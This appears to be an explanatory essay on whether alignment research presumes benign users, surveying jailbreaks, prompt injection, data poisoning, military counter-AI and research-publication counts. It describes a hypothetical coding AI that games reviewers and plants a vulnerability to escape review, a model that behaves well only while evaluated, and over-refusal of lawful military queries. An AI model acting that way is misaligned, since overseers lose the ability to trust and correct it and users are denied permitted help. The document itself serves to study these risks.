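# Does AI alignment research assume a benign deployment environment?

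## Who might be hostile: users, outsiders, insiders or the model

AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the objectives their developers intend. Most of these systems are now large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and write software. A model connected to tools such as a browser or an email account becomes an agent that can carry out tasks with little supervision. Some national-security analysts object that alignment researchers test these systems on people who want them to work, and so leave out the hostile people they will also meet once deployed. Alignment researchers dispute this. Which side is right depends largely on who counts as hostile, and the candidates include users, outsiders, insiders and the model itself.

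Misalignment is a system's pursuit of objectives other than those its developer intended, whether or not anyone caused this on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a large group of researchers, defines it more broadly: the intentions that matter may be those of users, communities or society as a whole. The narrower definition is easier to apply to attacks. A benign environment is one in which nobody who supplies inputs, data or instructions is trying to make the system fail. It can still be difficult, with vague requests and odd data.

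A threat model specifies who might cause harm, what they can do and what they want. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker along four dimensions: position (an outsider, a user or someone in the supply chain), knowledge of the model's inner workings, goal, and persistence. Two papers can therefore both study a hostile setting but assume very different attackers, such as an outsider who sees only the model's answers and gets one try, or a supplier who can alter the model and keep at it for months.

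### Four possible opponents

The user is the most familiar of the four. A user who wants something the developer has ruled out, such as working malware, may phrase the request so that the model fails to refuse. Such an input is called a jailbreak, and deliberately using a system to cause harm the developer does not want is called misuse. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST's terminology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", which the system's main user carries out by sending it queries. The user's intent is not always clear. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) note that casual users also feed hostile inputs to AI systems out of curiosity or for amusement, and cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

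An outsider can attack a system without using it. When an agent reads web pages or emails for its user, it puts that text into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and the model may follow instructions hidden in the text. Such hidden instructions are called a prompt injection. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives as examples a website author who embeds hidden prompts in a page and a document owner who poisons a PDF. In these cases the user is innocent and may fetch the hostile content without knowing it.

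Someone may also corrupt the system before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data plants material that makes the trained model misbehave. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, the attacker has built a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues describe an image classifier that returns the attacker's preferred label whenever a square of white pixels appears in the picture. Attackers can also compromise agents through the third-party tools and plugins they load. An insider, such as an employee with access to the training data or to the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), may not need to trick anyone. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, list malicious insiders alongside hackers, criminal organisations and states.

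The model itself can also come to act like an attacker against its overseers, even when no person intends harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's research strategy, describes a hypothetical coding system whose developers reward it for the number of its changes that go into use. The system learns to get changes accepted, whether or not the code is good, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it enough to relax their checks, it submits a change with a hidden vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without review.

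An environment can thus be benign in one respect and hostile in another, and recent papers on agent security differ in which parties they treat as hostile. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) assumes that attackers control web pages, documents and add-on components, but that users, agent vendors and model providers are honest. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a much longer list of adversaries, including malicious users, insiders and hostile agents. It attributes an agent's hostility to somebody compromising it, misconfiguring it or giving it a manipulated assignment, and does not include a bad objective learned in training among the causes.

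*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) covers 21 published systems through which users grant permissions to agents. Ten of them assume a "benign but fallible" agent, one that outside data may mislead but that is not itself working against the user. One considers a hostile agent provider, and six state no threat model at all. The count has no category for an agent that turns on its user unprompted. The sample is narrow, and trusting the user makes sense in a system built to protect the user. Still, these are security papers, and they assume the model is well-meaning more often than they assume it of any other party. According to the national-security objection, alignment researchers do the opposite, worrying about the model and trusting the people around it.

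### Google DeepMind's risk areas

Shah and colleagues group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because they hold that bad human actors and bad AI actors call for different mitigations.

| Risk area | Who is the adversary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | A hacker gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system | A system gives wrong answers that survive its overseers' checks, though it has the information to know they are wrong |
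| Mistakes | Nobody | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | No single party | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact in a way that causes harm |

The DeepMind researchers distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the system "knows", a word they use very broadly. A harmful output is misaligned if it comes from an intrinsic reason the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is something already in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, even if it can't put that reason into words. If the system tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the cause lies outside the system.

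They conclude from this that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, which they define as a property of the model. Misuse depends on the deployment, so assessing it requires looking at who is using the system and for what. This gives alignment researchers a principled reason to study a model with no attacker present. But examining the model suffices only "for specific inputs", and a hostile person mainly supplies inputs that nobody thought to examine.

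The areas overlap, as Shah and colleagues say. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Poisoning also falls under both, because corrupted training data is an intrinsic reason for bad behaviour and a hostile person put it there. Prompt injection fits the scheme worst. It is not misuse as defined, because the user did not ask for the harm. It looks like a mistake, because the model may not recognise the harm, but mistakes are supposed to involve no adversary. Shah and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is exhaustive, and a reader who takes "the user is the adversary" as a full account of human hostility will miss the outsider.

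Lin and colleagues instead use "security" for deliberate attacks and "safety" for everything else. They class misaligned objectives as non-malicious failures, along with software bugs and specification errors. Part of this difference is only about wording, since DeepMind's coding system doesn't involve a malicious human either. But the classification affects how people test. Engineers test for bugs by sampling, which works poorly against an opponent that chooses when to act.

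### Average case and worst case

An analogy from Lin and colleagues shows why. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob recomputes it, and if noise has garbled the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve alters the message on purpose, she can use the same rule to attach a new checksum, and Bob won't notice the change. To detect tampering, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Testing on noisy lines would not have revealed this problem, because the checksum works against noise.

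Qi and colleagues generalise the point. In their account, safety work has mostly aimed to stop a system harming its surroundings, and security work to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Accidents of a known kind are fairly stable over time. With enough data an engineer can estimate how often each happens, apart from the occasional complete surprise, and work on the common ones. Attackers adapt to whatever the defender does, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attack, and security researchers tend to assume the worst case. The difference shows in what each side tries to minimise:

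- Average case: choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D.
- Worst case: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x) over all x in S.

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, and L for the loss, which measures how bad the model's output is. E is the average over D, the distribution of inputs the developer expects, and S is the set of inputs an attacker can supply. A terrible output on a very rare input hardly changes the average in the first problem, but it alone determines the result in the second.

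Qi and colleagues argue that a developer does not escape the first problem by adding hostile inputs to the training data. Developers collect prompts through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model fail, and then train the model to be less likely to comply with them. This is still average-case work, because it lowers the expected loss over a fixed collection of attacks. So a researcher whose data includes attacks may still have assumed a benign environment, depending partly on whether anyone then searched for attacks that still work.

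Average-case protection still has value, because a filter that a determined attacker gets past may prevent a great deal of accidental harm. Qi and colleagues warn against dismissing such measures just because somebody has broken them. They also warn against assuming that a safety process will address security. The US Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices in 2014, although manufacturers already worked under a framework for managing safety risks. Some research funders also separate the two subjects. In a 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a language model, the word "safety" appears 299 times and "security" five times, though a word count is crude evidence and this one covers a single company's document.

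Nuclear regulation has the same split. For accidents, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. For attacks, the US regulator, the NRC, describes a "design-basis threat", an adversary with stated attributes whom a plant must be able to defeat "with high assurance". This worst case has an upper limit, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes as the maximum severity of attack that a plant's guards must be capable of repelling. Not everyone is satisfied with this approach. The National Academies' *Security Risk Assessment* (2016) recommends estimating the risks of attack, even though it acknowledges that the likelihood is hard to estimate because it depends on motives and means that outsiders may never learn. Somebody also has to set an upper limit on the set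 S for AI.

Simple arithmetic explains the habit of assuming the worst case. Suppose one ordinary request in a million triggers a serious fault. A service that handles ten million requests a day will have about ten such failures daily, and a test of a few thousand typical requests will very probably find none. The fault is negligible for an ordinary user, but a person who discovers which request causes it can trigger it every time. The same model therefore has an average failure rate of 0.0001% and a worst-case rate of 100%.

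An attacker who has not found a sure method can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 63% in a hundred attempts and about 99% in five hundred. If the developer makes the model ten times harder to break, so that p is 0.1%, the chance in five hundred attempts falls to about 39%, but five thousand attempts bring it back to about 99%. If a program generates the attempts, making ten times as many may take little extra effort.

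Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Repetition helps less than the formula suggests when a model refuses a request for a stable reason, because the model will also refuse small variations of it. Repetition helps more when the attacker learns from each refusal. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a trade-press article from Help Net Security, reports that prompt injection succeeds about 50% of the time when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer who tested every attack once would then correctly report that the system resists about 93% of them, even though an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

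A misaligned model could itself exploit the same gap between average and worst case. Shah and colleagues are most concerned about a system that appears benign while its developers are evaluating it and pursues its own objective afterwards. Such a system would fail when failure served its objective, rather than at random on one request in a million, so its test results could not be used to estimate how often those occasions arise.

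## The national-security objection

The strongest form of the objection is that alignment researchers have tested models on willing users, and so have worked on an easier problem than the one armies, intelligence agencies and power companies have to solve. In a conflict, some people's job will be to make a model misbehave, and they may have years to prepare, a large budget and a spy inside the company that built it. The objection combines four claims, any of which could be true even if the others were false.

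| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers test models with cooperative users | Few alignment papers or benchmarks include anyone who is trying to make the model fail | Alignment teams routinely attack their own models and adapt when an attack fails |
| Training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness presupposes a civilian setting | Models refuse or mishandle lawful military work because of that training, not because they lack knowledge | Models handle such work well once they know who is asking and with what authority |
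| In conflict, an opponent chooses the unfamiliar situations a system meets | Models that cope with randomly chosen unfamiliar cases fail on cases an opponent has picked | Opponents cannot find such cases, or cannot stage them in the field |
| An opponent can compromise data, suppliers and staff | A little planted data or a single insider can change a model's behaviour without the developer noticing | Developers usually catch the tampering, or later training removes its effects |

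Reading the published research would largely settle whether alignment researchers assume cooperative users. The other claims are about what happens to models after deployment, so testing them requires experiments or records of real attacks.

### Testing with cooperative users

Almost no named analyst says outright that alignment researchers ignore attackers. Lin and colleagues come close when they group misaligned objectives with accidents and leave deliberate attacks to security specialists, but they are proposing a division of labour, not criticising how alignment researchers do their part. Some defence-minded writers treat alignment and adversarial testing as a single task. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a proposal for judging whether military AI is ready for use, calls alignment "arguably the foremost criterion" and suggests testing it with adversarial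 scenarios. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) requires AI to be reliable and governable before it is given more control over defence systems, and quotes an official warning about data poisoning.

A more common complaint is that the tests have little to do with war. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* that only about 2% of benchmarks are defence-related. Most of those cover text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, which testers care about because somebody might want to do harm. The low figure therefore suggests that testers rarely consider use in a military headquarters, but it is poor evidence that they assume all users are friendly. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks recommends testing planning tools with adversarial scenarios, degraded communications and incomplete intelligence,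 and calls reasoning benchmarks "the easy part".

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both at the AI Now Institute, go much further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. Engineers call a system safe if it is sufficiently unlikely to harm people, the environment or important assets in a particular use, whereas alignment researchers ask whether it pursues the goals people intended. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still be unsafe. They cite reports that the Israeli military used general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models handle Arabic poorly. A mistranslation could help put the wrong person on a target list even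 if the model had no bad objective and nobody attacked it.

They would return to the procedure engineers developed for nuclear power during the Cold War. Elected representatives and regulators first decide how much risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then turn the accepted risk into a target for each protective function, which they can express as a Safety Integrity Level. A function at level 1 may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at level 4 no more than 0.01%. Finally, the builder writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets its target in its particular setting.

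AI companies have adopted the term "safety case", but Khlaaf and Myers West object that the companies' versions rest on claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying the claim or defining a catastrophe. They have a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in cybersecurity means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond, but at AI companies means probing the model itself. A model could do well under such probing even if the unit relying on it had no way to detect an attack.

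This is a serious criticism of how companies would show that a model is fit for military use, but it differs from the charge that they test only with cooperative users. It relies on concepts and history, not on measurements of how often an aligned model misses a military standard. The proposed remedy also suits accidents better than attacks. A Safety Integrity Level is an average failure rate, whereas nuclear regulators use the design-basis threat for attackers. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise that safety and security interact, but the numerical thresholds they defend do not describe an adversary.

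### Training for a civilian setting

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers and two co-authors for the Center for a New American Security, points out that national-security work regularly requires the opposite. An intelligence system must withhold information from a user without the right clearance, operational security may require deception, and an army uses force. The paper concludes that current methods "may not directly transfer". It does not reject them, and it notes that leading developers have begun to publish specifications stating whose instructions a model should follow and within what limits.

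Two groups have measured part of the problem, with very different results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from three US sources: the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation. One question concerns the limits on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attackers must take feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. Models rarely refused to answer, and when they did, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to have triggered their filters.

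In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 queries that US Army veterans had written without AI help. The models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% of the queries, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answering about 4% and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus about 39%. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. They asked the veterans for realistic queries that a model might treat as unsafe, so the figures don't measure how often a soldier's ordinary request fails. Johns and colleagues had screened their questions to keep violence out, which probably lowered the number of refusals. DeepSeek R1 answered the largest share of the veterans' queries among the public models, yet it refused questions in nine of the twelve ARMOR categories, so whether a model refuses depends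 a good deal on the wording.

Together the results suggest that models are fairly accurate about the rules of war, but that many refuse to answer the kind of question soldiers ask when applying those rules. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers can change refusal behaviour from one release to the next.

However, a soldier whose request is refused is not an attacker. Over-refusal is the opposite of a jailbreak, and the obvious fix for one makes the other worse. If a developer trains a model to explain explosives to anyone who claims to be a soldier, it will also explain them to an impostor. A military user needs a model that can tell who has authority to ask for what. The CNAS paper calls this "a meaningfully harder problem", and testing with a cooperative user who always gives a true name and rank would reveal little about whether a developer had solved it.

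The US Department of War (2026), until recently the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that it was one of three memoranda issued that day and that Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the department tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Contracts are to permit "any lawful use", and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive non-statutory requirements. Officials must also remove "blockers" in areas that include testing and certification.

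The strategy does not define alignment, as the CNAS analysis notes, so it is unclear what "imperfect alignment" covers. The lexicon of the department's own AI office defines alignment by whether a model represents human preferences or values. Under that definition, a model that refuses a lawful order and a model that pursues the wrong target could both count as imperfectly aligned, though the dangers are very different. The strategy also complicates the account Khlaaf and Myers West gave the previous year. They feared that talk of alignment would displace established military testing. The Department of War has put speed ahead of alignment and also told officials to clear obstacles in testing, but it justifies this by an arms race, which is the reasoning Khlaaf and Myers West had warned about.

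### Situations chosen by an opponent

War produces situations that nobody trained for. The national-security objection requires only that a model fails in some unfamiliar situations and that an opponent can find them. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that the neural networks behind current models cannot solve tasks outside their training data and so cannot cope with the fog of war. That is too strong as a general statement, since models now handle many problems that are new to them.

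An experiment described in CNAS's paper illustrates how this could happen. Researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the far right. The agent succeeded every time, but when the researchers moved the coin, it ran past the coin to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. As long as the coin stayed where it was, no test could distinguish the two objectives. For a military system, peacetime conditions may match those of training for years. An opponent has every reason to change those conditions, and does not need to understand the system's objective to do so. Trying unusual manoeuvres and watching the response may be enough.

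The CNAS paper argues that conflict may expose hidden misalignment in this way. It describes war as unusually prone to novel situations and says misalignment may be more likely to surface there, "especially as adversaries actively seek to disrupt AI systems". It also acknowledges that there has been only limited research into whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it operates in military systems.

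The main CNAS argument does not depend on an enemy, because misalignment can arise in training without one. On this account, misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in three ways. First, making a system more capable usually reduces its errors, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, a more capable version will be better at finding them. Second, a misaligned system can pass its tests, as the coin-seeking agent did. Third, its errors tend to go in the same direction. An unreliable logistics program wastes some supplies here and there, while a misaligned one may keep making choices that add up to a serious weakness.

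The CNAS paper *Off Target* argues that, until recently, armed forces limited their use of AI because the models were not good enough. As models improve, it argues, commanders will want to give them more data and authority, and the limit will be whether anyone can trust them. The paper treats hostile compromise as a separate danger that calls for many of the same tools. It recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model working against its operators, with access to email or code repositories, and looks for ways to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. *Off Target* lends some support to the idea that opponents make misalignment worse, but it does not support the idea that alignment researchers have forgotten about opponents.

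### Corrupted data, suppliers and staff

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the term "counter-AI operations" for efforts to deceive, corrupt or disable an opponent's AI systems. In a hypothetical example from an article by West Point's Modern War Institute, an army collects photographs of a rival's armoured vehicles to train a recognition system. The rival suspects this and paints a red star on every vehicle that may be under surveillance, so the system learns to identify the rival's armour by the stars. When war comes, the rival sends out vehicles without stars, and the system fails to detect them. The rival could also paint stars on civilian vehicles, so that the system reports civilians as combatants.

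The rival in this example has poisoned the training data without touching a computer. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because test photographs taken in the same period would show the same stars, and the system would score well on them. Like the coin-seeking agent, the system learned to rely on something that accompanied the right answer in training, but here the rival arranged the coincidence.

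In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of rivals' military AI, under the legal authority it uses for covert action. Conti considers recruiting an engineer who works on the rival's system the method most likely to succeed, but also the riskiest. Introducing many small distortions over time would be harder to detect than making a single large change. Conti warns that rivals can do the same to the United States, which is especially exposed because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data. An essay in The Forge likewise argues that Australia should prioritize breaking adversaries' AI over building the best or the most AI of its own.

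General-purpose models make military systems easier to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that commercial models are not kept separate from those in military use. If a company trains one model on public data and sells it to both banks and armies, an attacker can reach the army through the public data. Alignment training does not obviously prevent this, since whoever controls part of the data also influences what the model learns to treat as correct. The claim about compromised data, suppliers and staff therefore most directly challenges the assumption of a benign environment.

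But advocates of counter-AI offer mostly hypothetical examples. A contributor to the national-security publication The Cipher Brief, who led digital transformation at the CIA, reports having seen adversarial AI operations "firsthand" and says the attacks are "not theoretical". The contributor then asks readers to imagine a bank insider who skews a loan system's training data, and a drone that mistakes specially patterned military vehicles for civilian infrastructure. Classification may explain why the examples are imaginary, but outsiders still have little to check. Researchers have documented some real poisoning campaigns in civilian settings.

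### Doubts about attacks in the field

The best-known dissent from within defence research comes from the RAND Corporation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked whether an enemy could use in practice the attacks described in thousands of academic papers. They imagined a US force, Blue, using cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable object that its enemy, Red, wants to hide. AI systems analyse each feed, another system combines the results, and people review the combined results.

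In a laboratory test, secrecy gave Blue little protection. Researchers trained a small image classifier that labelled 73% of its test pictures correctly, then attacked it. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who had neither its training data nor its design, and had to build a substitute model to practise on, still cut it to 18%, a difference of ten percentage points. Blurring this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera preserved only two more points.

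Nevertheless, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies. An attacker in the laboratory can alter the pixels directly, but an adversary in the field would first have to break into the military's network, and once inside it could do far more destructive things. Without that access, it has to put paint, stickers or reflective surfaces on real objects and hope that these work from the air. It must also collect and label its own data, and deceive several kinds of sensor at once. Older methods of concealment, which do not target the algorithm, are often cheaper and more effective.

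The conclusion has limits, most of which Zhang and colleagues state themselves. They studied hiding but not decoys, partly because their sponsor preferred that, and their laboratory model was deliberately simple. More important today, they examined systems that classify images and signals, not language models that read documents and act on them. Much of their case rests on how hard it is to get a hostile input in front of the sensor. That difficulty largely disappears for an agent that browses the web or reads incoming email, because an attacker can publish a page or send a message.

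In a later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) urge the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog's account of the report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct swarms of autonomous decoys. This is a forecast, but it concerns the tactic that the 2022 study set aside.

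DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives a more cautious verdict than either the advocates of counter-AI or the 2022 RAND team. On its undated page for *SABER*, a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, DARPA writes that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Most tests took place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. DARPA concludes that the risks "remain largely unknown" because the military has limited ability to test its deployed systems. In a DARPA article, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, adds that researchers have not fully explored how an enemy might combine several weaknesses.

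Work is under way to test whether such attacks succeed outside the laboratory. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that the defence company will develop attack techniques and tools for SABER. According to AFCEA, an association for defence communications and electronics, the plan includes four exercises over nine months, with repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. If the attacks fail, the RAND conclusion will look stronger for vehicles, but that would not settle the question for language models.

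Another doubt is whether the model is the right thing to worry about. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, drew on interviews, scenarios and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars. The study lists many ways to attack military AI, including stealing model weights, poisoning data, blinding sensors and damaging data centres. Kunertova finds that none of these vulnerabilities differ in kind from existing cyber risks, and identifies humans as the most vulnerable element, exposed to phishing, manipulation and the loss of skills they hand over to machines. An enemy who can trick an operator may not need to trick the model. But Kunertova also expects the consequences to grow as armed forces come to depend on AI, and warns that as these systems become more complex, it will be hard to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction.

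## What alignment researchers study: papers, benchmarks and funding rules

### Papers at the main conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026. In 2026, a language model used the papers' titles and abstracts to sort each into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety and assigned each of those a single topic.

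| Topic | What researchers do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Study what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to break them | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Look for ways to make models fail | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections around models | 199 | 9% |
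| Scalable oversight | Help people supervise work they can't fully check | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead their overseers | 34 | 1% |
| Control | Limit the harm an untrusted model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Nine other topics | | 224 | 10% |

Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards account for 783 papers, about a third of the total. These are the topics in which researchers are most likely to have a hostile person in mind. If "alignment research" means everything in this table, the field does consider attackers. Only 43 papers are on scheming and control, which treat the model itself as the possible threat. Papers on attack and defence therefore outnumber those on scheming and control by about eighteen to one at these conferences, although the national-security objection is that researchers distrust the model and trust the people around it. The ratio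 exaggerates the difference, because concern about deceptive models also motivates some of the work on interpretability and oversight.

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But robustness's early lead rests on very few papers, because the three conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in those first three years, compared with 999 in 2026 alone. About nine-tenths of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Work on dangerous capability evaluations, scheming and monitoring has grown from almost nothing.

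How "safety" is defined matters a good deal here. A paper on fooling a traffic-sign classifier might count as reliability research, or not as safety research at all. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong) until September 2025. It had reached 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announces a continuation of it. The list consists of preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal or conference to accept them, so its total is not directly comparable with the 298 robustness papers. But the gap is so wide that most research on attacks must lie outside those 298.

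The conference count also leaves out preprints that no conference accepted, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of safety research. This probably affects control more than robustness, because control is a new topic and much of the work on it has appeared in those forms. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that partly fills the gap. Its compiler started from about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read the 3,000 or so that were clearly about AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. It includes preprints, but it is skewed towards the topics of the first 350 papers, and the compiler acknowledges that blog posts are still under-represented.

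An analyst who complains about "alignment researchers" may well mean people at organisations known for safety work, including the large AI companies, but most of the papers come from elsewhere. Only about 600 of the 2,328 have a confirmed link to such an organisation or to a funder known for safety work. In 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available. The published totals do not break down topics by organisation, so the third of papers on attack and defence could be mostly by academics who would not call themselves alignment researchers.

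### Older reviews and company papers

Adversarial attacks are less prominent in a review that counted papers differently. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They added others by following citations from eleven influential papers, then screened nearly 2,800 candidates and kept 383. When they sorted these into eight types of risk, adversarial attacks ranked sixth by number of papers. The largest category was noise and outliers, which covers mislabelled training data, corrupted images and similar problems that can arise by accident. The smallest was "undesirable behaviour", which includes agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction.

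By this measure, safety researchers mostly assume a benign environment, though a difficult one. But the search term "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics, whereas the 2026 classification put reliability in a separate class. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it missed most of the research on jailbreaking language models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warn that they left out forum posts and many preprints. Their map of which terms appear together in titles and abstracts is perhaps more informative than the ranking. It shows attacks and defences in a separate cluster from reinforcement learning, classification and the social side of safety, each of which has its own cluster.

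The AI companies published even less on robustness in the years when they were turning language models into products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one papers (39%) were about improving the use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability. Ten (13%) were about robustness, and none were about controlling untrusted AI systems. These figures come from the corrected version of September 2024, because a bug in the code had left relevant papers out of the first version.

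Even the count of ten robustness papers may overstate the attention to attackers. Delaney and colleagues define robustness as good worst-case performance on unusual inputs, and one of their examples, a facial recognition system that does badly on groups it rarely saw in training, involves no attacker. The count could also be too low, because they allowed each paper only one category, and some of the nine papers on safety evaluations test whether a model could help somebody design a weapon. Counting all nine would bring the share to 24%. They also point out that companies have a good reason to keep robustness research private, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to how much of this work companies do.

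Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined a broader set of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that company researchers increasingly concentrate on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI addressed high-risk areas of deployment such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only four papers in the database were about moderation and filtering, although these are among the main protections around a deployed model.

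This supports the part of the objection about laboratory conditions, but gives much weaker support to the part about hostile people. Strauss and colleagues searched for words like "clinician", "copyright" and "hallucinations", and only a few of their terms, such as "phishing" and "disinformation", point to an attacker. They also criticize the companies' risk disclosures for concentrating almost exclusively on malicious use and so neglecting the harm a company may do in the ordinary pursuit of profit, which is the opposite of the national-security complaint about intent.

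### Benchmarks

Benchmarks show what researchers measure, beyond the interests their papers show, and a developer who wants a good score will work on whatever the benchmark rewards. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen benchmarks. They include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Two coders from outside the team scored each benchmark on eight dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured). Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

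All sixteen scored zero on verification support, meaning none tests whether a model helps its user check an answer. Fifteen scored zero on whether the user can steer how the model reaches its answer. The coders also found that the way researchers build a benchmark matters more than where its data come from. Chatbot Arena earned points on four dimensions, but Arena-Hard, whose makers filtered its prompts from Chatbot Arena, earned a point on only one.

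Vishwarupe and colleagues then tested whether the omissions matter. They gave three models the same tasks under four sets of instructions and scored 180 transcripts. Instructions to support verification raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score on that dimension from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A score for a model on its own is therefore weak evidence of how a product built on it will behave. The same reasoning should apply to attacks, since a model tested only on typed questions may be used in a product that feeds it strangers' emails.

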